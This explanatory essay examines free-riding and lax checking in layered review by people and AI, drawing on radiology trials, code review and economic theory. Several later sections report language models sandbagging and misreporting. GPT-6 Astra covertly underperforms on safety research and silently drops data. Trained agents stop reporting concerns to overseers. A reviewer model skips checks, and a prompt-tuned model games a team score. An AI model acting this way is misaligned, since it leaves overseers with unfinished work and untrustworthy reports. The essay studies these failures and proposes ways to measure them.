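| 67% | Works by hand | 75% | 60% | 82% |
| 69% | Passes on AI's work unread | 69% | 59% | 83% |
| 72% | Passes on AI's work unread | 72% | 57% | 84% |
| 76% | Passes on AI's work unread | 76% | 53% | 86% |

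When the AI improves from 67% to 69%, the weak checker's success rate drops from 75% to 69%. The AI has to reach 75% before the organisation gets work as good as it had before the drop. The weak checker is making a rational choice, because the effort saved is worth more to them than the lost accuracy. The strong checker always uses the AI and checks its work, though a little less carefully as the AI improves.

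A small difference in checking skill can also switch a worker from doing all the work by hand to giving it all to the AI. When the AI is right 65% of the time, a worker whose skill is 0.35 on the model's scale does everything by hand. A worker whose skill is 0.36 gives everything to the AI, spots 35% of its errors and is right 74% of the time, slightly less often than the first worker.

These jumps occur because the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so the worker does best by delegating either all of it or none. Huang and colleagues show that the change becomes gradual if each additional bit of delegation is more burdensome than the last. Among workers who already use the AI, the amount of checking also changes gradually with skill. The model therefore predicts a sudden switch from doing the work to delegating it, but not a sudden one from careful checking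 to none.

All of this can happen even when everyone judges the AI accurately, but misjudgement makes it worse. If the weak checker believes the AI is right 70% of the time when it is right only 60%, the success rate falls to 60%. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how such misperceptions affect whether a more capable AI improves joint performance.

Huang and colleagues also fitted the model to one clinician who read the same 38 cases with and without AI. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the experts' on all 14 possible findings. The clinician got 17 cases right alone and 15 with AI, while the AI alone got 14. The clinician also spent about a third less time per case with AI. Huang and colleagues present this as an illustration of their model, not a test of it. The result looks like delegation with weak checking, but a difference of two cases could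 easily be chance.

### Saving effort, automation bias and fatigue

People may overlook a machine's mistakes because they are saving effort, trust the machine too much (automation bias), or are too tired to notice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on automation bias and fatigue. People are more likely to agree with a machine if they see its answer before forming their own. People who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention to what they are approving ("approval fatigue").

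The remedies differ because each cause makes people respond differently to a change in their work. The table shows the response to expect from each cause alone.

| Change | Saving effort | Automation bias | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker has more to gain from finding errors | More checking | Little change | Little change once the checker is tired |
| The checker learns that the machine has got worse | More checking | Less extra checking than the news justifies | Little change |
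| The checker decides before seeing the machine's answer | Little change | More errors caught | Little change |
| The checker gets fewer files and more rest | Little change | Little change | More errors caught |

In practice the causes overlap, since a tired person also has more reason to save effort. Years of relying on a machine can also weaken the skill needed to find its errors, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that this damages oversight in the long run.

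People can also use a machine badly without reducing their effort or trusting it too much. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes research by Alex Moehring and collaborators on hundreds of professional radiologists. The AI alone did better than about three-quarters of them, yet radiologists who had access to it did no better on average than those who didn't. They gave its predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also overlooked that the AI often used the same information they did, so they counted the same evidence twice, which a bonus for effort would not correct.

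Requiring more human review can do harm if it tires the reviewer. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a safeguard that decides which of an AI coding agent's actions need a person's approval. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action at first. After a certain number of reviews, each further one lowers the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. The table gives the results for a deliberately difficult set of 125 actions.

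| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This result comes from a simulation with no human reviewers, and Turan states that it follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve. If the reviewer never got tired, sending them everything would be safest. The simulation shows that the number of checks can be a poor measure of safety even when the reviewer is fully motivated, but finding the best share to send would require measuring how fast real reviewers tire.

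### A robot that missed five defects

In the earlier experiments at the Technical University of Berlin, people monitored an automatic controller alongside a human partner. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) replaced the human partner with a robot. They had 42 students look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards, in four blocks of 80. The images were blurred except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of each board they looked at and for how long.

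Twenty-two participants worked alone. The other 20 received boards that a robot arm had apparently already marked for defects. The robot's marks were perfect in the first three blocks, but it missed five of the 24 defects in the last block. People working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five, and those working after the robot found 3.30. The reported p-value is 0.029, which fits a one-sided test. A two-sided test would probably have narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, so this result needs repeating with more people.

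The two groups did not differ significantly in how much of the boards they uncovered or how long they searched. Both uncovered around 90% of each image and sped up from about 19 seconds per image to 11. They also gave similar ratings of their effort and sense of responsibility. The participants who followed the robot seem to have searched just as much but paid less attention, which Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch call "looking but not seeing".

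Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since people working alone had searched for just as long and still found 85% of these defects. Participants also seem unlikely to have been saving time or physical effort, since they set their own pace and could have skipped parts of the boards to finish sooner. But concentration is tiring, and they could have concentrated less without moving the mouse any less. The experiment did not vary what participants stood to gain from finding defects, so it can't separate this explanation from unconscious trust in the robot.

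In a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey, people inspected chemical products after a human partner who made almost no errors, and they checked less often as time went on. An organisation that logged each check would have noticed this decline, but it would not have noticed the problem that arose when people worked with the robot.

Even so, the person and the robot together found more defects than either did alone. If participants left the robot's correct marks in place, the final boards in the last block had about 22.3 of the 24 defects marked. The robot alone marked 19, and people working alone found about 80% over the whole experiment, which would be 19 of 24. The loss of attention meant the pair found about one defect fewer than they might have, but it more than doubled the share of the robot's misses that the person also missed, from 15% to 34%.

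### Copilot as a code reviewer

In February 2025, GitHub, the largest website for open-source software, introduced an AI reviewer called Copilot. It comments on proposed code changes, and a project's human maintainers then decide whether to accept the changes. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, compared 689 maintainers who began using Copilot with 1,902 who did not, from March 2024 to February 2026.

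Maintainers who adopted Copilot as a reviewer went on to review about 10% more proposed changes, with about 14% more comments on each. Much of the extra work came from how other people reacted to Copilot. Human contributors submitted many more changes in the first month but later submitted fewer than the comparison group, while submissions from automated accounts kept growing. People's changes also became smaller, adding about 14% fewer lines of code.

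At any given time, a change written by a person was 4% more likely to be accepted if Copilot had reviewed it, while a change from an automated account was 21.5% less likely to be accepted. The faster acceptance of changes written by people could mean that maintainers were leaving the checking to Copilot, or that Copilot's comments helped authors fix their mistakes earlier. The slower acceptance of automated changes and the additional comments suggest that maintainers were not simply approving whatever Copilot had reviewed.

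Xu and colleagues measured workload and speed, not how many faults got through, so their data can't show whether the code became safer. Maintainers also chose whether to use Copilot, and those who did may have expected their projects to grow. The study does show that an automated reviewer can increase the work of the people who review after it. If they tire as Turan assumes, even an AI that reviews well could leave them with less attention for each change.

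### A machine in place of a second radiologist

Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently. Trials that replace one of them with AI directly test an automated reviewer in safety-critical work, and they cover far more cases than any study of safety assessments could.

The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial compared different combinations of radiologists and AI on the same women's mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of such studies, reports that one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a margin of uncertainty from no difference to 9% more. AI alone found 2% fewer than two radiologists, with a margin from 7% fewer to 4% more.

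However, ScreenTrustCAD provides little evidence about whether radiologists read less carefully when a machine replaces a colleague. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI was a third reader alongside the usual two, and that the radiologists could not see its results. They therefore had no machine verdict to rely on, and each still had a human colleague. The trial shows what a radiologist and the AI can achieve together when the radiologist reads as carefully as before.

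Simulations based on past readings have the same limitation. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers applied Google's AI to 115,973 mammograms from the British health service. Replacing the second reader with the AI in the simulation reduced reading time by 32% and raised cancer detection by 17.7%, but the human readings came from radiologists who had worked under the old system. When the team tried the AI at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, its thresholds needed adjusting because the new images differed from the old ones.

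MASAI, a randomised trial of almost 106,000 women in Sweden, is a better test of behaviour because the radiologists had the AI's advice when they read the mammograms. The AI sent about 90% of mammograms to one reader and the riskiest to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

| | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
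| Share of cancers that screening found | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In a trial comparing AI-supported mammography screening with double reading, AI reduced reading work by 44%. The cancers that appear between screenings matter most here, because they include those that readers missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that the rate of these cancers was 12% lower with AI, though the result is compatible with a rate from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore supports the conclusion that AI-supported screening is no worse than double reading by this measure. It also found clearly more cancers at screening with AI.

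The MASAI trial can't show whether radiologists slackened, because it compared AI-supported screening as a whole with double reading. If they did, the AI's help more than made up for it. The trial also used only one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* quotes the study's first author, Jessie Gommers, as saying that the study does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI.

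Other programmes have had similar results. In a study in South Korea, where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram, AI support raised detection by 13.8% without significantly changing the number of women called back. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that a non-randomised German study of 463,094 women detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. In a smaller comparison in *ESR Essentials*, radiologists caught 86% of cancers with AI support and 83% without it, and spent almost the same time on each case (149 and 146 seconds). Reading time also stayed the same in the circuit-board experiment, but people there caught fewer defects, so time alone is a poor guide to how well someone is checking.

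Breast screening also shows a limit of the contracting paradox. Only about seven women in every 1,000 in the standard group of MASAI had a cancer that was found at screening or before the next one. A radiologist who called every mammogram normal would be right more than 99% of the time, and by the earlier formula would need a bonus of almost 150*c* per woman to start looking. Radiologists read carefully without any such bonus, presumably because of their training, sense of duty and the prospect of missing someone's cancer. According to Wharton's summary, professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails. Screening suggests that they can sustain much of it when the target is rare, although these radiologists were looking for disease and not for a machine's mistakes.

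A British trial that began in November 2026 may help settle whether this continues when the other reader is a machine. It will test AI as a replacement for the second mammogram reader among 700,000 women at 30 sites (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

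## Whether automated reviewers free-ride themselves

The earlier calculations for panels with a machine assumed that the machine checks every file with the same care, whoever else is checking. But a language model that controls how many documents it opens and when it stops can do less. Several experiments published in 2026 tested whether language models do less, and most used games with the payoffs written into the instructions.

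A model may do less work for reasons other than free-riding, so the experiments have to show why it did less as well as how much less.

### A check that helps someone else

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, designed a game for two language models. Each must choose among several options, one of which is unsafe, and only the other model can find out which. To check, the other model must give up a small task worth 0.35 points and incur a query cost *k*. It can then post a warning. The game is based on the economist Bengt Holmström's theory of teams, in which people do too little when they bear the full burden of their effort but receive only part of what it produces.

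In the simplest version, the partner follows a script, so the team succeeds if the tested model makes the query and fails if it does not. Success is worth one point in total, of which the model receives a share *α*. The model therefore gains from the query only if

*α* > 0.35 + *k*.

If *k* is 0.10, a query deducts 0.45 points from the model and earns the team one point, but the model gains only if its share of that point is above 45%. Malenfant varied the share and the deduction separately, over 3,015 decisions per model. Three models switched between querying and not querying close to the predicted threshold.

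| Model | Queries when the share is 0.05 too small | Queries at the break-even share | Queries when the share is 0.05 larger than needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |

Two other models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5, made the query more than half the time regardless of their share. Fable 5 made it in 98% of the decisions where doing so lost it points, and Opus 4.8 in 46%. Opus 4.8 made the query only 15% of the time when its share was just below break-even, so it must have made it more often at smaller shares, which self-interest cannot explain. Both models probably understood the payoffs, since they answered every question about them correctly. In their written reasoning, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping the other model from an unsafe choice.

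The results changed when two copies of a model played the full game without a script. Fable 5 queried only 56% of the time when the query was free, and 6% of the time when it cost 0.15. GPT-5.6 Sol became more generous. When a query costs between 0.15 and 0.30, each player gains by skipping its own, but both lose if both skip. Sol still queried 99% of the time at the bottom of this range and 70% at the top. So the most generous model in one version was among the least generous in the other, and neither version alone could show whether a model is a free-rider.

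The game also leaves out an important part of layered review, because the team needs both queries and one model's effort can never replace the other's. It can show whether models do less when they have little to gain, but not whether they do less because a colleague is already checking.

### Generous partners

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which effort can be redundant. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute zero, two or four to a shared fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund falls short of 120 units, a disaster may wipe out everyone's savings. A fair share is 20 units.

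In some games, one model played with five scripted partners. If the partners always give four units, the fund reaches its target without the model. If they never give anything, the model cannot reach the target alone. The model's best choice in both cases is to give nothing. The table compares its average total contribution in these games with what it gave when playing with copies of itself.

| Model | Partners give nothing | Partners are copies | Partners give the maximum |
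|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 20.9 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 19.9 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.4 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 35.1 | 32.9 |

The first three models gave most when their contribution was most likely to matter, as players in the threshold game should. Most models also gave less when their group included more copies of Grok 4.20, which tends to give far more than its share.

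Not all of this is free-riding. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed less alongside Grok mainly because they stopped once the fund had reached its target, which didn't harm the group. GPT-5.6 Luna gave less while the fund was still short, which is much closer to skimming a review because diligent colleagues will probably find the error.

Other behaviour in the game had little to do with incentives. Four of the five models gave about as much when there was no risk of disaster and their contributions protected nothing. Telling Claude Haiku 4.5 in one sentence that only its own cash mattered cut its contribution in that case from 18.0 units to 0.3. Several models could also correctly identify which strategy paid more at a given level of risk, but kept contributing the same amount.

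Qwen3-235B usually gave two units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. It skipped the last contribution as often when the group needed it as when the others had already given enough, so this seems to be a habit tied to the round number. The group was harmed as much as if Qwen had skipped it deliberately. Groups of six Gemini models always reached the target, but groups of five Geminis and one Qwen reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

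Generous partners can also lead a model to contribute more. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun et al., 2026), groups of five older models played a game in which every token given to a common pool returns 0.32 tokens to the giver, whatever the others do. When the models could exchange messages, copies of Qwen Plus playing together contributed something 62% of the time. In groups of one Qwen and four Claude models, the rate was 99.5%. One player's contribution never makes another's redundant in this game, so generous partners gave Qwen no extra reason to hold back, and it seems to have followed their example. Checks that find the same errors are more like contributions to the threshold fund, where generous partners can make further contributions pointless.

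These percentages are not very stable. Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed 96% of the time in one experiment and 55.5% in another that seems to have had the same conditions.

### A reviewer that checks everything or nothing

The experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) is much closer to real review. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs containing nine figures from companies' financial filings. Some briefs had one planted error. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time, so checking every figure took nine lookups. The prompt set the time for each lookup at 3 minutes and the time lost to a missed error at 10 hours. A full check therefore takes 27 minutes and is worth making if the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%.

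The prompt also stated how often the drafts contained errors. When this figure was accurate, the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of cases. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in just over half of reviews, and at 10% or higher it always checked every line. Partial checks would have been useful, since a single lookup caught 32% of planted errors and three caught 48%.

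Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of drafts contained an error when 30% did. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. None got through when the prompt gave the true rate. Under the time values set in the prompt, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes in missed errors. A warning to treat the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the stated rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

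The reviewer failed to correct the figure only when it had not opened any line that exposed the error. A log of lookups would therefore have revealed the lapse, unlike in the circuit-board experiment, where people searched as much as before but overlooked more.

This is not quite free-riding, because the reviewer did not pay for the lookups itself and the prompt charged checking and missed errors to the same account. A principal with those costs would also want the reviewer to skip drafts with an error rate of 2%. The harm came from false information about the drafts. The experiment shows that an automated reviewer's effort can depend heavily on its trust in the author, but it did not test whether effort also depends on the number of other reviewers.

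### Learning to work in a team

Training can change how much a model contributes. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in teams of up to nine copies that all received the same reward for the team's result. At several points they also had it play games that were not part of the training.

In a public-goods game without punishment, players contributed an average of about half of what they had at training step 50 and 81% at step 100. Average contributions fell to 31% at step 150 and recovered to about half by step 200. From step 150 onwards, nobody contributed in the final round of 71% of games, compared with 23% at step 100. When players could punish one another, average contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

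The model also became more cautious in a stag hunt, where at least six of eight players had to join. The share of players who joined fell from 98% to 56%. Their written reasoning mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff more often, but did not become more openly self-interested. In terms of the threshold game, these players held back because they feared too few others would join, whereas a free-rider holds back because others are doing enough.

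The same training increased checking in the team's actual work. The share of projects in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. One likely reason is that a useful review raised every agent's reward, including the reviewer's, so the reviewer received full credit for helping the team. However, Zarov and colleagues counted any message that evaluated another agent's work and gave a verdict as a review, so the rise does not show how thorough the reviews were.

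A reviewer must also tell the principal what it finds. In a test where agents could take control from a human committee, none did, but they became much less likely to report their concerns. At step 50, every run included a report to an independent inspector. From step 100 on, at most 7% of runs included a report to the inspector or a petition to the committee. Zarov and colleagues suggest this happened because training never rewarded reports to outsiders, but they did not test that explanation.

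### Less work on safety research

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a report on its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI's researchers had noticed that Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions or invented obstacles when they used it for safety research. IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes one case in which a project made no progress for several days until the researcher switched to another model.

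OpenAI then gave Astra pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored almost the same on both versions.

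Open refusals explained little of the gap, which was still five percentage points without them. It was 4.7 points after OpenAI also removed cases where the model's private reasoning included an intention to hold back secretly. But when OpenAI removed every case with even a brief ethical doubt in that reasoning, the gap fell to 0.75 points. The doubts and the missing work were closely associated, although this does not prove that one caused the other.

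Astra withheld effort, but this was not free-riding. Both versions of a task required the same work and gave Astra the same chance to leave it to someone else, so neither factor can explain the difference between them. Astra's response to instructions also points to another cause. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes a researcher as saying that telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger. A free-rider would normally have more reason to work when a mistake matters more. The researcher's simpler explanation was that the model regards these tasks as questionable but avoids refusing openly. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research, though IT之家 notes that the company could not rule out motives missing from the recorded reasoning.

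The principal still faces moral hazard, because unfinished work looks finished. But the remedies for free-riding may not help. Stressing how much depends on the review could make the problem worse, and adding copies of the model would add reviewers with the same doubts. Instructing the model to decline openly would at least let the principal find another reviewer.

It is uncertain how far the problem extends to reviewing a safety assessment. One of OpenAI's examples was an experiment that trained a model to evade monitoring, which gives more cause for ethical doubt than checking a report for mistakes. In other examples, though, Astra dropped some test samples from a safety evaluation and left data out of an export, both without saying so. A reviewer that did the same could skip a section and still approve the whole document.

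### What effort costs a model

In most of the experiments on models, the burden of effort was just a number in the prompt. The model loses nothing when it "spends" 27 minutes on lookups. The more than 500 sessions in Lijo's experiment would have cost $9.27 in total at list prices, or less than two cents each. A model that responds to the stated burden is following instructions. Whoever writes the prompt can lower the number or leave it out, but a principal has no such control over how tiring people find a 60-page report.

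The operator pays for the computing that a model uses. This affects the model's choices if the operator limits how much text it can produce or how long it can work, because checking then takes time from other tasks. Avalon's teams worked against a deadline and, with up to eight specialists, spent about 30% of their working time on coordination, including reading and writing messages. Teams that spent almost no time or more than 40% of it on coordination scored below average. If each agent had its own time limit and was rewarded only for its own task, reviewing a colleague's work would take time from that task, much as it does for a person.

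Training can also make a model act as though it were avoiding effort. OpenAI found that Astra's gap between safety and capabilities tasks grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. In one test, a scoring system used in that training rated help that was secretly reduced above both open refusal and complete work. OpenAI could not establish that these ratings caused the gap.

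Any process that rewards only results may teach a model to skip checks. Malenfant used a program that repeatedly rewrote Muse Spark 1.1's instructions to raise its score in the team game. The team's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, while Muse went from making queries at 51% of opportunities to 0.3%. The new instructions relied on a pattern in the practice games, where the most attractive option was always unsafe. Success fell to 12.5% when the pattern no longer held, and to zero when it was reversed. A reviewer tuned on familiar errors could likewise get perfect results without checking, as long as the errors stayed the same.

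A principal can estimate the checking time implied by a model's behavior from when it stops checking. If a missed error wastes *L* minutes and the model stops once the chance of an error falls below *ε*, it is acting as though a check takes *εL* minutes. In Lijo's experiment, *L* was 600 and the model stopped checking at a threshold between 2% and 5%. That implies 12 to 30 minutes for a full check, which fits the 27 minutes in the prompt. The method would be more informative if the prompt didn't say how long lookups take, because the result would then reflect the model's own defaults.

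### From games to real review

Games with stated payoffs show that some models can adjust their effort to incentives very precisely. These games are a less reliable guide to what a model will do when simply told to review a document. A change of format made Fable 5 much less generous, and one sentence about cash nearly eliminated Claude Haiku 4.5's contributions at zero risk. Avalon's training increased the model's peer review at work but made it less willing to rely on others in a stag hunt.

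Some evidence suggests that games predict behaviour at work. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) compared how 41 openly available models played six games with how well teams of the same models analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. Models that chose higher effort in a weakest-link game wrote more accurate reports, even after allowing for general ability. The games were also much faster to run than the team tasks. But nobody gains by doing less than the others in a weakest-link game, so the result is only weak evidence about free-riding. The models came close to the best group outcome in 64% of weakest-link games but only 2.4% of public-goods games, where a player can gain by contributing less. The teams also wrote reports rather than checking someone else's for errors.

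Researchers could test this directly by giving a model real safety assessments with planted errors and varying only what they tell it about other reviewers. They would tell it that it is the only reviewer, that four others are carefully reading the same document, or that four others have signed it without reading it. A free-riding model would check less in the second condition than in the other two, while a model whose effort doesn't depend on other reviewers would check the same amount in all three.

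The prompt should not attach a numerical penalty to effort, or the test will mostly measure arithmetic. The experimenters would need to record which pages the model opened and which errors it found, to distinguish a model that checks fewer pages from one that opens the relevant pages but misses the errors. They could also borrow OpenAI's method and present the same content as a safety assessment and as an ordinary technical report, in case the subject itself reduces effort. They should also include some naturally occurring errors, since planted ones may be easier to find.

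The test would need about 200 errors in each condition to detect a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of errors found, by the usual statistical standard, and more if many of the errors were in the same document. A human panel would take years to review that many, but a model could do it quickly. The experimenters would have to repeat the test for each new model, because GPT-5.6 Sol showed no sign of the problem that OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra.

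## Payments, audits and assignments that restore effort

When reviewers leave the checking to one another, the head of the organisation can try to change what each gains from a careful check. One way is to promise the panel a bonus if the work under review turns out to be sound. A bonus alone is usually too weak to restore effort, however the reviewers divide it.

### Why a shared bonus falls short

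Suppose five reviewers have nothing at stake except a bonus worth 5,000 hours of work, which they will split equally if no serious error escapes. As in the earlier example, each stands to gain the equivalent of 1,000 hours, and every 50 hours of combined reading divides the probability of an escape by ten. The reviewers will therefore stop after a total of 83 hours, although 118 would be best for the group.

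Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that this problem is general. Let *x* be the value that a team produces, *aᵢ* one member's effort, *vᵢ*(*aᵢ*) the burden of that effort, and *sᵢ*(*x*) the member's share of the value. For the team as a whole, more effort is worthwhile until

∂*x*/∂*aᵢ* = *vᵢ*′(*aᵢ*),

but the member stops where

*sᵢ*′(*x*) × ∂*x*/∂*aᵢ* = *vᵢ*′(*aᵢ*).

These conditions agree only if *sᵢ*′(*x*) = 1, so every member must receive all of any extra value. If the shares add up to *x*, their slopes add up to one, so the slopes can't all equal one in a team of two or more. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, calls this argument a "fake proof" because it covers only smooth sharing rules, and then gives a better one. Rasmusen (1987) explains the intuition that someone who shirks keeps all the effort saved but shares the loss with everyone else. Rasmusen also found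 that the theorem can fail when team members dislike risk.

Holmström's solution is to bring in an outside party, so that the team's pay no longer has to equal what it produces. In a version described in online notes titled *Holmstrom (1999)*, members share the value equally if the team reaches the efficient level, and otherwise each bears the entire shortfall. If a team of five falls short by 100, each member loses 100. The team loses 500 in total, and the 400 beyond the shortfall goes to the outsider. If each reviewer in the example stood to lose 5,000 hours over an escaped error, their total reading would rise from 83 hours to 118.

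Few reviewers could afford such a loss. According to the notes, the threat is also open to renegotiation, since a team that has fallen short would rather divide what is left than give it up. An outsider who keeps the forfeited money may also profit from failure. The head would be a safe choice for that role only if an escaped error did the head more harm than the forfeits were worth.

*How to share it out* (2017) describes a rule that divides a team's entire output among its members and still produces efficient effort, provided that their pay can depend on a ranking of their efforts, which need not be perfectly accurate. But Glover notes that comparative contracts typically have several equilibria, and that people may quietly settle on one the principal did not intend. For example, five reviewers could all agree to skim, because the ranking would still place one of them first.

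### Fines and standards of care

Varian applied similar reasoning to legal liability and found that, when safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the best rule is to fine the party who can reduce the risk with the least effort. The fine should equal everyone else's losses, so that this party weighs the whole group's loss against the effort of preventing it.

Fining a reviewer for escaped errors can save work as well as improve safety, because the person with the most to lose is not always the best at the job. Suppose one reviewer values catching an error at 1,000 hours of work and needs 50 hours of reading to cut the probability that it escapes by a factor of ten. An expert needs only 25 hours for the same reduction but values catching the error at 400 hours. Without a fine, the slower reviewer reads for 83 hours, the expert does nothing, and 2.2% of errors escape. If the expert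 is fined the equivalent of 1,000 hours for each error that escapes, the expert reads for 53 hours, the slower reviewer does nothing, and only 0.8% escape.

The expert could pay this money to the other reviewer as compensation. The other reviewer would then have no reason to read, which does no harm here because the expert should do all the reading anyway. In general, compensation distorts the behaviour of the person who receives it, and Varian warns that excessive payments could lead people to try to get injured. Fines also punish careful people who are unlucky, and they have little effect on reviewers who expect to leave before anyone discovers the error.

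If reviewers cover separate parts and a flaw in any part is fatal, making one reviewer pay for all of the other's losses fails. The compensated reviewer would stop reading, which would make the other's work useless. For this weakest-link case, Varian recommends a negligence rule, under which a reviewer pays for the other's loss from an escaped error only if the reviewer fell short of a set standard of care.

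Suppose two such reviewers each value safety at 1,000 hours, and one needs 50 hours and the other 100 for each tenfold reduction in risk. Left alone, they reach an escape probability of 4.3% at best, the level the slower reviewer would choose. A standard of 74 hours for the faster reviewer and 149 for the slower one lowers this to 3.3%, which is best for the pair. If one complies, the other gains nothing by doing more or less than required. Varian notes that less careful equilibria remain, but a legal standard gives both parties an obvious equilibrium to aim for. The rule's main drawback is that someone has to establish how carefully each person read, which a signature doesn't show.

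### Deciding who reads what

Naming one responsible reviewer costs almost nothing, and it sped up code review at Meta. It makes clear who is responsible for reading, but it doesn't raise that person's stake in the result. In the running example, a single named reviewer would read for 83 hours, the same total as a panel of five. The organisation also loses the chance that another reviewer will catch what the named one misses. The named reviewer can still sign without reading, or may lack the power to stop a release.

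*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) offers a way to check whether reviewers have that power. It counts someone as responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point, that person could have prevented it whatever the others did. Suppose a release goes ahead unless three of five reviewers object, and they all vote at once. No reviewer can stop the release alone, so none is responsible for a bad one in this sense. If two reviewers each have a veto, both are responsible for any bad release.

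Mohsen and Naumov proved that if control can be divided so that at least *k* parties are responsible for every harm, it can be divided among only *k* parties with the same result. A head who wants two people answerable for every release therefore doesn't need a panel of ten. But the theorem covers only the power to prevent harm, so it doesn't ensure that a reviewer with a veto will read the file.

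If reviewers are given different parts, nobody else checks the same pages, yet in the simplest case this does not increase total reading. Suppose the error is equally likely to be in any of five parts, and each part takes a fifth as long to read as the whole. Each reviewer stops after about 17 hours, which again makes 83 hours in total and lets 2.2% of errors escape. However, an escaped error can now be traced to one person, so the head can base a fine or bonus on individual work. If each reviewer stood to lose 5,000 hours over an error in their own part, total reading would rise to 118 hours.

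The drawback of dividing the work is that only one person sees each part. The arrangement fails when the flaw is in how the parts fit together, for example when every test result is accurate but the results together don't support the conclusion.

Hiding earlier verdicts stops reviewers from copying a colleague's conclusion or letting it shape what they see. It does not remove the incentive to free-ride, since reviewers in the threshold game relied on one another even though they never saw each other's choices. When efforts add up, hiding how much work earlier reviewers did can help more, because a reviewer can't push work on to the next person by visibly doing less. But under the weakest-link rule, reviewers do better if they can see and match each other's care. Hiding verdicts also leads to duplicated work, and it fails if the reviewers talk to each other.

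### Planting known errors

Real errors are often too rare to give a reviewer much reason to look for them. Suppose one file in 1,000 contains an error, a careful check takes the reviewer *c* in effort and always finds the error, and the organisation pays a bonus for each error found. The organisation can plant extra errors without telling the reviewer which files contain them, then remove them later. The table shows how this changes the reviewer's incentive.

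| Share of files with a planted error | Average number of files per error, planted or real | Smallest bonus per error that makes checking worthwhile | Expected reward for a check if the bonus is 20*c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000*c* | 0.02*c* |
| 1% | 91 | 91*c* | 0.22*c* |
| 5% | 20 | 20*c* | 1.02*c* |
| 10% | 10 | 10*c* | 2.02*c* |

A bonus of 20*c* covers only 2% of the reviewer's effort without planted errors, but all of it if one file in 20 contains a planted error.

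The smallest sufficient bonus averages *c* per file in every row, including the first, because the organisation pays only when the reviewer finds an error. Paying for correct files instead would take 1,000*c* per file to motivate the same check. But few reviewers would work through 1,000 files for one reward. A very large bonus for real errors might also tempt an author and a reviewer to create an error and share the money.

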